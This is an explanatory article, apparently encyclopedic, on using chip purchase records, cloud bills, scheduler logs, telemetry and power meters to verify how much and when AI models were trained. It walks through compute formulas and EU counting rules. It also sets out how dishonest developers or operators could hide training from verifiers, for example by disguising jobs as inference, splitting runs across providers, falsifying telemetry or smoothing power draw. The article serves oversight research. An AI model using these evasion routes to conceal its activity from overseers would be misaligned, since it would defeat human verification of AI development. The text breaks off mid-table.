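# Hardware and cloud records as evidence of AI training

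## What is recorded when an AI model is trained, and by whom

Hardware and cloud records are the documents and measurements companies keep that show who bought AI chips, where the chips are, who rented them and for how long, and how heavily they were used. Training a large AI model takes so many chips that a developer can hardly avoid leaving such records, often with several companies. Researchers have proposed that a verifier (any outside party who has to be convinced, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court or a foreign government) could use these records as evidence of what the developer trained.

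Most public knowledge about the computing used to train a leading model comes from the company that built it. In December 2026, for example, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that training most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Such figures can determine whether a developer has legal duties, because some laws set thresholds in operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such rules, found no independent technical mechanism for verifying that the reported amounts are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

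### What a training run is

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets or changes these weights, from its start to the last saved copy. It takes place on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The most familiar kind is the data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's equivalent of scientific notation. A run's total FLOP is its training compute. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and it can use the same chips.

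*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models at this scale. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs does not fit in one building, so Meta links several nearby buildings into a single network. The engineers divide the chips into groups of thousands, and each group works through its own share of the training data. In every step, a group runs data forward through the model, then runs a backward pass that computes how each weight should change. The groups exchange the computed changes and add them up, and every chip updates its part of the weights. A normal step takes about 20 seconds. From time to time the chips save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume.

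In a training run on 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 18 minutes. To find the faulty part quickly, a diagnostic tool at Meta fetches data from all the GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. Large runs therefore generate detailed telemetry (readings of a machine's own operation) even when no regulator requires it. Salpekar and colleagues note that the data, usually less than a megabyte per GPU, stay in the servers' memory only temporarily, and engineers who want them for repairs have little reason to keep them for years.

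Training runs are long as well as large. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run occupied 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions. That is about 21 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one accelerator in use or reserved for one hour. Someone had to buy those chips, and house and power them for the whole run.

### Who sees what along the supply chain

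A chip designer such as NVIDIA knows what it designed and to whom it sold, but it cannot automatically see how a chip is being used in someone else's data centre. NVIDIA offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects data on inventory, power draw, temperature, utilisation and errors from a customer's machines. The service also checks the integrity of their firmware through attestation, a signed statement from the chip about itself. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the collecting software so that owners can see what data leaves their premises. NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and installed by the customer, so an owner with something to hide can choose not to enrol.

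Next, server makers build accelerators into complete machines. They keep purchase orders, serial numbers, delivery details and, for chips under export control, documents that identify the end user. Some also audit where their servers went. Suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment hold similar records, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that these could help to reveal hidden sites. All these records concern where hardware is and who has it, so they cannot show what anyone computed on it.

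The operator is whoever controls the data centre and its machines. It can meter the electricity, watch the network and track the health of each server. A compute provider is a company that rents out accelerators, and it is often the operator too, so it has all of this plus a commercial relationship with the customer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, drew on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers to work out what they ordinarily collect. They found several layers:

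- Customer details, such as names, billing addresses, payment data and the internet addresses from which people log in.
- Billing data: the hardware a customer requested and the number of hours of use.
- Readings for the whole cluster, including power consumption and traffic between servers.
- Readings from inside individual servers, such as how busy the chips' cores and memory are, which some providers collect and others do not.

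The same study rates these layers differently as evidence. A customer can fake much of the identity information. Billing data are very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter, because the provider generates them when it allocates machines. Cluster and server readings fall in between, since a customer can alter them by changing how a job behaves, though this would probably slow the job.

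Where the measuring software runs also affects how much control the customer has over it. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* describes an agent that the customer configures to gather GPU metrics for a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that occupies all or part of a physical one. A provider's own meter outside the virtual machine may give coarser readings, but the customer cannot switch it off.

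The developer is at the end of the chain and has the code, the training data, the settings of the run and the checkpoints. It ordinarily has the most complete view of anyone in the chain, and it has the greatest interest in what a verifier concludes.

### Why an outsider's record can count for more

Financial auditors have long faced the problem of deciding which records to trust. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for auditing listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal company sources alone. A compute provider is knowledgeable because it allocated the machines, and independent to the extent that it gains nothing from a false account of the customer's training. Its billing records have a further advantage because the provider and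 customer have opposite interests in the size of the bill, so each has reason to object to an error that hurts it.

A record's reliability also depends on how it reaches the verifier. Under the PCAOB standard, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. When a company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must evaluate whether it is reliable, which includes testing either whether the company has modified it or the controls that would prevent this. By the same logic, an invoice that a verifier receives from the cloud company is better evidence than a copy forwarded by the developer.

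Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can narrow the difference. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the corresponding public key can check. If the provider signs its invoice, the verifier can tell who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, even if the developer forwards it. Neither tool shows that the invoice was accurate when it was issued.

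A criminal case in the United States illustrates that last point. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced charges, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, over about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a company in Southeast Asia had bought from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false papers naming the buyer as the end user, while many of the servers went on to China. When the manufacturer came to audit the stock, the defendants allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later government inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. One defendant was a co-founder and senior vice president of the manufacturer. The defendants are presumed innocent. If the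 allegations are true, the manufacturer's records were wrong even though a third party kept them, because the buyer supplied false information and an insider helped.

Independence weakens further, and sometimes disappears, when the developer and the operator are the same company. Meta ran the training described above on its own private cloud, and Google builds data centres for its own products. Heim and colleagues pointed in 2024 to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They argue that both sides of such arrangements profit from rapid progress in AI and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest protections for whistleblowers, rules to keep provider and customer sufficiently independent, and direct inspection by the regulator. Clusters that developers own also leave a gap in the records, because there may be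 no rental contract or invoice.

Independent review of internal records helps only in part. In 2026 Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, to review internal data and interview staff about how fast its AI development was moving. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), a co-founder said that METR was completely independent in its conclusions, but accepted that the company's redactions made the work harder for others to check. The data still came from Anthropic, and an auditor would want to test the accuracy and completeness of such data before relying on them.

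### What the evidence has to establish

A verifier who wants to reconstruct a training run has six things to find out, and no single company's files cover them all.

| Question | Records that bear on it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing? | Number and type of chips, hours of use, utilisation (the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the work achieves) | Compute provider, operator |
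| What kind of work? | Power draw, memory use, traffic between servers | Operator, compute provider |
| When? | Reservation times, dated telemetry | Compute provider, operator |
| On which chips? | Serial numbers, inventories, assignment of machines to jobs | Server maker, operator |
| For whom? | Contracts, payments, identity checks | Compute provider |
| With what data? | Datasets, code, settings of the run | Developer |

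Under an agreement that forbids very large training runs, an inspector would want to know that certain chips were *not* used for one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding hardware that could not support a large run, such as one person's computer, and then verifying that the remaining chips are doing something else. This is harder than confirming a declared run, because overlooking a single cluster can make the conclusion wrong.

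Hardware records are weakest for the last row of the table. A provider may meter how many bytes enter a cluster, but a dataset of novels and a dataset of genetic sequences can look identical on that meter if they are the same size. Providers generally do not look inside customers' files unless they must to keep the cluster running or the law compels them. Some customers also use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a job from the company that hosts it. *C8s* (2026) describes such a system, designed for customers who trust the cloud company to house the machines but not to operate the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Heim and colleagues consider it currently impossible to check which dataset a developer used without direct access to the customer's code or data. Confidential computing could eventually let a customer prove one chosen fact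 about a job and keep the rest private, but in 2024 they judged that these techniques were not yet fully validated in production.

US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report whether they had trained large models on biological sequence data. A provider's power and billing records could have supported or contradicted a figure for training compute, but could not have established whether the training data was biological.

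### Four roles for compute providers

Much of the later work on this subject starts from the four roles that Heim and colleagues propose for compute providers. As a *securer*, a provider protects models, data and infrastructure from theft and attack. As a *record keeper*, it collects and retains high-level information about customers and their use of chips. As a *verifier*, it checks claims, for instance that a customer is who it says it is (a know-your-customer or KYC check, as in banking) or that a job matches the customer's description of it. As an *enforcer*, it restricts or cuts off computing for a customer who breaks the rules. A verifier in this sense is an intermediary, which may itself have to convince the outside verifier defined earlier.

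Record keeping is the least demanding of the four. Providers already do it to bill customers, detect fraud and maintain their machines, and Heim and colleagues rate it highly feasible. They also distinguish it from reporting, since a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires, for example when investigators need to know who trained a system that was involved in an accident. Verification requires judgement, and a false alarm may bring an innocent customer to a regulator's attention. Enforcement against an account is technically easy because the provider controls the machines, but enforcement against a particular model would require the provider to see the customer's code or data.

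The scheme depends on large-scale AI work passing through a limited number of providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an objection that capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make this approach partly obsolete because people can run them without relying on a few large cloud providers. This objection mainly concerns the use of models after training. For training itself, the greater worry is decentralised development, in which a developer spreads one run over many smaller clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the growing success of this method as a challenge to verification.

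### The dishonest tenant and the dishonest operator

How far any of these records can be trusted depends on who might be lying. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes two adversaries. The first is a tenant, a customer who controls the software on rented chips but not the machines. A dishonest tenant wants to train without the provider noticing. It may disguise the job as inference or as something unrelated to AI, or split a run among several providers so that each sees only an unremarkable part. It cannot alter the provider's invoices or power meters.

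How much a tenant controls depends on the contract. In Rahman and Tajdari's model, the provider keeps control of the host operating system and the hypervisor. Under a "bare metal" rental, Heim and colleagues explain, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server and the provider keeps control of the network. A bare metal tenant can therefore tamper with readings taken by software on the server much more easily than with readings taken at the network switch.

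The harder case is a dishonest operator that wants to hide training from an outside verifier. It controls the whole software stack, so it could in principle turn off the telemetry or replace it with invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari's detection method works against such an operator only if the operator cannot disable or falsify the chip's readings and cannot feed synthetic ones into the monitoring channel. Software alone cannot guarantee either condition. Both adversaries still face the same physical constraint, because the backward pass in training takes roughly twice as many FLOP as the forward pass and consumes energy however the job is labelled.

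A verifier can also place its own instrument outside the operator's machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a hypothetical tamper-evident electricity meter at a facility that has declared only inference. It compares three kinds of operator. A compliant operator runs only inference, and a "benign" one trains without regard to the meter. A concealing operator knows the detector and its alarm threshold and reshapes its workload to stay below that threshold, which slows its training. The study assumes that no operator can tamper with the meter. It does not model an energy store large enough to flatten the facility's load entirely, which would erase the signal.

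## Working out how much computing a run used

Data centres do not ordinarily meter FLOP, so a verifier who wants to know a run's training compute has to calculate it, either from the hardware (how many chips ran, for how long and how heavily they were used) or from the model (how many weights it has and how much data it processed). The hardware and model figures usually come from different companies, so a verifier can use a cloud provider's bill to check a developer's account of its model.

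### From bills and logs to chip-hours

A cloud bill is the most direct source for a run's chip-hours, but it covers every hour the customer reserved, including any when the chips sat idle. A customer that reserves 10,000 chips for 90 days but trains on them for only 60 pays for 21.6 million chip-hours, while the run used 14.4 million.

The job scheduler's log can separate the two. A scheduler is the program that assigns waiting jobs to free machines. For each job, it typically records who submitted it, which machines it ran on, when it started and stopped, and whether it finished or crashed. Customers who rent a whole cluster often run their own scheduler, in which case the developer keeps the log, not the provider.

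In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database accounting for all the GPU-hours it uses. One row of their example lists a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, along with the user, model, training script and data mixture. Other rows cover different chips, including older NVIDIA models and Google's own. An hour on a new chip can provide as much computing as several hours on an old one, so a verifier has to convert the hours to a common unit before adding them up.

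NVIDIA's standard tools report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which the chip was running at least one program, so a chip can show 100% while most of its arithmetic units are idle. Finer counters record how often the units that multiply matrices are active, which is closer to the utilisation figure needed to calculate how much computing a run used.

Energy meters provide a cross-check. The H100 chips that Meta used to train its Llama 3 models are rated at 700 watts each, according to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At full power, a thousand of them would use about 0.7 megawatt-hours in an hour. If the meter for a hall of 1,000 of these chips shows only 0.2 megawatt-hours for that hour, they cannot all have been training at full speed. A high reading is weaker evidence that they were, because a building's meter also includes the energy used by cooling,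 networking and ordinary processors.

### The hardware formula

In guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the hardware formula as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP and

- N is the number of chips;
- L is the time they ran, in seconds;
- H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, which the manufacturer publishes;
- U is the average utilisation over that time.

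If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed image generator whose published documentation lists 200,000 hours on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

A provider can supply N and L from its own files, and H is public. U, the utilisation, is harder to determine because it depends on how well the developer's software keeps the chips busy. It must also be measured over the same hours as L. If a verifier takes the hours from a bill that includes idle days and the utilisation from a period when the job was running well, the total will be too high.

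### The model formula

The second formula needs no hardware records at all:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, here meaning the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The formula is for dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the weights and on the intermediate results. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains that each of these two calculations takes about as much computing as a forward pass, which adds another 4. This count leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to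 the others in a passage. Attention typically accounted for less than 10% of the total for the models in that paper, but its share grows with the length of the passages.

Both inputs are easy to misread. D counts a token each time the model processes it, so one of the Commission's examples, a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a D of about 10 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on any one token, and for these *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active weights in P. Its table includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights but uses 13 billion per token, and which trained on 17 trillion tokens. That gives 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using all 400 billion weights would give 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about thirty times too much.

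A developer can also use the formula to measure utilisation. Meta reported that its first 65-billion-weight LLaMA model processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP per second, or 47% of the chip's peak of 312 trillion. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts the figure at 49%, mostly because it includes the computation for attention.

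### Llama 3.1 405B by both routes

Few developers publish enough to work out a large run's computing both from the model's size and training data and from the chip time used. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in July 2024. The company reported 405 billion weights, about 15.6 trillion training tokens and about 30.84 million H100-hours of training time.

By the model formula, training took

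6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The hardware route starts from 30.84 million chip-hours, or 1.11 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if they had run at full speed the whole time. The two routes agree if average utilisation was about 35%.

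Meta's paper reports higher utilisation, between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of training. If the chips worked at those rates whenever they were training, between 9% and 20% of the chip-hours went on something the model formula does not count. The hundreds of interruptions are one likely cause, because the chips had to restart and repeat some work after each one. The published hours may also include fine-tuning after the main run, which the 15.6 trillion tokens do not cover. Attention calculations probably explain part of the gap too, especially in the last stage, when the model trained on very long passages. Meta did not break the hours down, so an outsider cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

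A verifier with only the bill would have to guess the utilisation. At 30% the total would be 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and at 50%, the figure in the Commission's examples, it would be 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That range is tolerable for a large run, and there is some reason to think it holds more widely. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment comparing published training runs, finds that utilisation in large runs has barely changed over the years.

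Estimates for small models can be much further off. The Commission estimates that an unnamed language model with one billion weights took 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and, again, 50% utilisation. By the model formula, that total would require about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest dataset in the *ÜberWeb* table. That table puts Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size, at 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's estimate. The two may be different models, but it looks as if either the 50% is much too high here or the hours included much besides the model's own training.

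### Where the errors come from

A hardware estimate can be off by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong number precision. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and an H100's peak rate roughly doubles when it uses 8 bits per number instead of 16. A bill does not show which format the customer used. The gap may be widening. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit rate of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips at 4.4 times the 16-bit rate. NVIDIA's datasheets also advertise doubled rates for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips certain zeros, but ordinary training cannot reach those rates.

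A chip repeats some of its arithmetic during a training run. When a run crashes, it resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. The hardware records include both attempts, but the model formula counts those tokens once. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, so a counter on the chip would register 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6, an increase of a third.

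The computing used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. This stage follows pretraining, the main training on text. The model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training favours the better ones. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, which use about 2 FLOP per weight per token. During generation, the chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their utilisation can be far lower than in pretraining. A verifier who applies a pretraining utilisation of 40% to the hours spent on generation will therefore overstate the FLOP, and an estimate based on the number of pretraining tokens will omit the stage altogether.

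Synthetic data, which other models generate, raises a similar problem because the generation can run as a separate job on separate chips. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), a model with 70 billion weights produced examples for one with 8 billion, and the paper counts the computing for generation and training separately. By the rules above, generating a token took about 140 billion FLOP and training on it about 48 billion. For one pass through the data, training the smaller model therefore took only about a quarter of the total computing.

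### How the European Commission tells developers to count

Whether such work counts toward the total depends on the definition used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to count training compute, because the AI Act uses that figure to help decide which models carry extra duties.

Developers may use any method, including either of the two formulas, as long as, in their best judgement, the error is no more than 30% of the figure they report. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and count all operations equally, whatever the numerical precision. So if two developers run identical clusters for the same time and one uses 8-bit numbers, that developer may correctly report up to twice as many FLOP as the other.

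For the purpose of deciding whether a model poses what the Act terms systemic risk, the general rule is to include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples on both sides:

| Activity | Include in the total? |
|---|---|
| Any computing that directly updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, even samples the developer throws away | Yes |
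| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation (teaching a new model from an existing one's outputs) | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
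| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, for example, it has to count the computing for all 100.

These rules can produce a total well below the computing the provider billed for. Suppose a developer spends months training a large parent model and then distils it into a smaller one for release. The developer must count the computing used to generate private training data for the small model, but not the computing used to train the parent. The provider's records cover all of it. To reconcile the bill with the reported figure, a verifier also needs the developer's job logs or some way to tell from outside what each job was.

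The 30% margin is hard to meet with only chip-hours. If Meta had estimated Llama 3.1 405B's total from its chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation, it would have got 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 31% too high by the Commission's measure if the model formula is correct. A developer can make a better estimate because it knows its own token counts. Near a legal threshold, however, even a permissible error can put a model on the wrong side. For example, a developer could report a true total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> as 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

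### How much the total reveals about a model

Even an exact total can be a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. In the same article, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of those were the most capable models of their time, and Kaplan adds that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run.

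An earlier outside estimate is consistent with this. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two. A 90-day run at 40% utilisation would then need about 5,400 H100s in a year and 900 in two, compared with 32,500 today, and an order for 900 chips is much harder to notice in a provider's books than one for 32,500.

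Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly under these conditions. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left one security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026. The LessWrong post by backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because those agreements are based on the assumption that dangerous systems need clusters large enough to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. The disclosure concerned "most" Claude models, and the strongest may have used more computing.

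The objection is serious for any rule that treats FLOP as a measure of danger. It has less force against keeping the records, because they establish a run's scale and timing, which outsiders have been bad at inferring. For example, Nesov first guessed that one family of Claude models began with a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, assuming 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens per weight. The developer's one-sentence disclosure led Nesov to revise the guess to 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which gives 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP under the model formula, about a quarter of the first estimate. In a similar case in 2025, Anthropic told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model.

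In both cases the correction came from the company whose models were in question. Outside review has not removed this dependence on the developer. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A cloud provider's bill would give a verifier a figure for chip-hours that did not come from the developer, though it would not show how capable a model is.

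Scale also still matters for capability. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithmic improvements that help little in small runs and more as training compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. To the extent that real improvements behave this way, a developer with few chips cannot get their full benefit. Kaplan also still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Much of that use happens outside any single training run, which is a reason to account for a company's whole fleet of chips.

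The main alternative under discussion is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies pace their work by it. In Kaplan's view, it tracks capability better than total FLOP does, but it misses whatever the later stages add. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Hiding a large number of chip-hours is harder, at least on rented machines, because another company has allocated the chips and charged for them.

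When a run took place can matter as much as how much computing it used. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. No test of a finished model could confirm that Anthropic had kept this promise, but dated allocation records and job logs could at least show whether thousands of chips had started on a new job in those weeks.

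## Telling training apart from other work

A cloud bill for 10,000 chips looks the same whether the customer used them to train a model or to answer questions from the public. The customer's code could show which it was, but providers generally do not look at it, and a dishonest developer could give an inspector the wrong code. Several research teams have therefore tried workload classification, which uses indirect signals such as power draw to identify a job as training, inference or something else.

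### Why training leaves a physical trace

Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because inference has no backward pass. In training, the backward pass is followed by the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights. The update reads and writes a lot of memory but does little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update is the clearest sign of training.

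A training cluster's power draw also rises and falls in a regular cycle, because the chips compute and then pause together to exchange their results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) puts this cycle at about one second, with computing taking up 55% to 80% of it. The swings can be large enough to cause problems for the electricity grid. Every few seconds, at the end of a training step, large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the servers keep regrouping them.

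A single snapshot of a chip is not enough to tell training apart from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. The ratio fell within the range for training in 101 of them. Reading a long prompt, for example, can match training almost exactly on this measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates number format as an unreliable signal because some developers also train large models with low-precision numbers. The more successful methods look at how a signal changes over time.

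### From the chip to the building

The chip's own counters are the nearest source of signals. NVIDIA GPUs report chip and memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic sent to and received from the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari read these nine values once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

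They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to 30-second stretches of the readings. It correctly labelled 98.2% of the stretches from runs it had not learned from. That figure covers the whole collection, including 421 training runs that the researchers had disguised, although the classifier could learn from other runs with the same disguises. It also worked well on new hardware, with accuracy above 99% on each GPU model when it had learned only from the other eight.

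All of these measurements come from real chips, but never from more than eight at once, and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights. A cloud provider can collect the readings itself, but a verifier who suspects the operator needs tamper-proof counters to trust the readings, which the next section discusses.

Another approach is to test the chip instead of reading its counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, send a GPU puzzles and time the answers, which take longer if the chip is busy with something else. Three of their four tests load different parts of the chip with calculations. The fourth fills much of the chip's memory with random data and requests a calculation that needs the data at moments the chip's operator can't predict. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of such data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds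 longer when the data had to come from the server's main memory. Running a language model with 72 billion weights on the same chip pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

This method is meant for cases where the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip. The verifier still has to trust its own clock and assume that nobody can produce the answers as quickly on other hardware. A slow answer shows that a chip or its memory is occupied, but it doesn't show that the chip is training a model. Monfared and colleagues ran their puzzles alongside inference, not training, and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. The three calculation tests also slow the customer's work and use extra power. The memory test has little effect on either, but it ties up memory the customer has paid for. The method looks most useful for checking that chips declared idle are in fact idle.

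Gargiulo and Kulp measured further from the chip, by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200. The probe detects changes in the current through the cables' magnetic field. Each recording lasted five seconds, at about ten million readings a second. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. The probe could probably be much simpler, since accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256.

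The operator's software cannot alter what such a probe measures, so the verifier needs to trust only its own instrument and whoever guards it. Using the probe requires physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site. Similar signals can also reveal details of the model, a privacy problem that a later section covers. The evidence comes from one card, so it does not include the exchange of results between chips. In all the inference recordings, the model read text without generating any, whereas a real service does both. This may have made training and inference harder to tell apart, because reading resembles the forward pass in training.

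One electricity meter at the edge of the site can cover every chip in the building. Measurements from whole data centres are proprietary, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They took the training part of the simulation from Ko and Zhu's model, whose settings come from published measurements. They built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real power traces.

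Their detector looks for a regular beat of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. It follows the beat as it speeds up or slows down, as happens in real runs when chips overheat or network links become congested. From five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% when the site's main job was inference. A simpler test that looks for a fixed beat caught 98% of steady runs, but only 23% once the beat drifted by a moderate amount. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, the detector caught just a third of the runs, so a meter that only totals energy for billing would not work.

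The largest training runs may cycle too slowly for this detector. Each step of Meta's training on 100,000 GPUs takes about 20 seconds, or 0.05 cycles per second. Shorter cycles within each step might still be visible, and a verifier could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of readings, but the simulation does not cover such a run.

The verifier owns this meter too, but the operator controls the wiring behind it. Data centres also have an innocent reason to smooth out the swings in their power use, which is to give the grid time to respond. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that does this by storing energy in the server rack, and it works with any training software. If operators install such equipment widely, a meter at the building's edge may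 record much smaller swings. Kimpson and colleagues note that the verifier could add a second meter between the storage and the chips.

Finding the beat also does not tell a verifier how large the run is, which matters because some sites may be allowed to train small models. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, concludes that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computing took place, so a verifier would still need the chip-hours.

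### How well disguised training stays hidden

Three of the four teams also disguised training as other work and measured how often their detectors still caught it.

| Study | Most disguises | Hardest disguise | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
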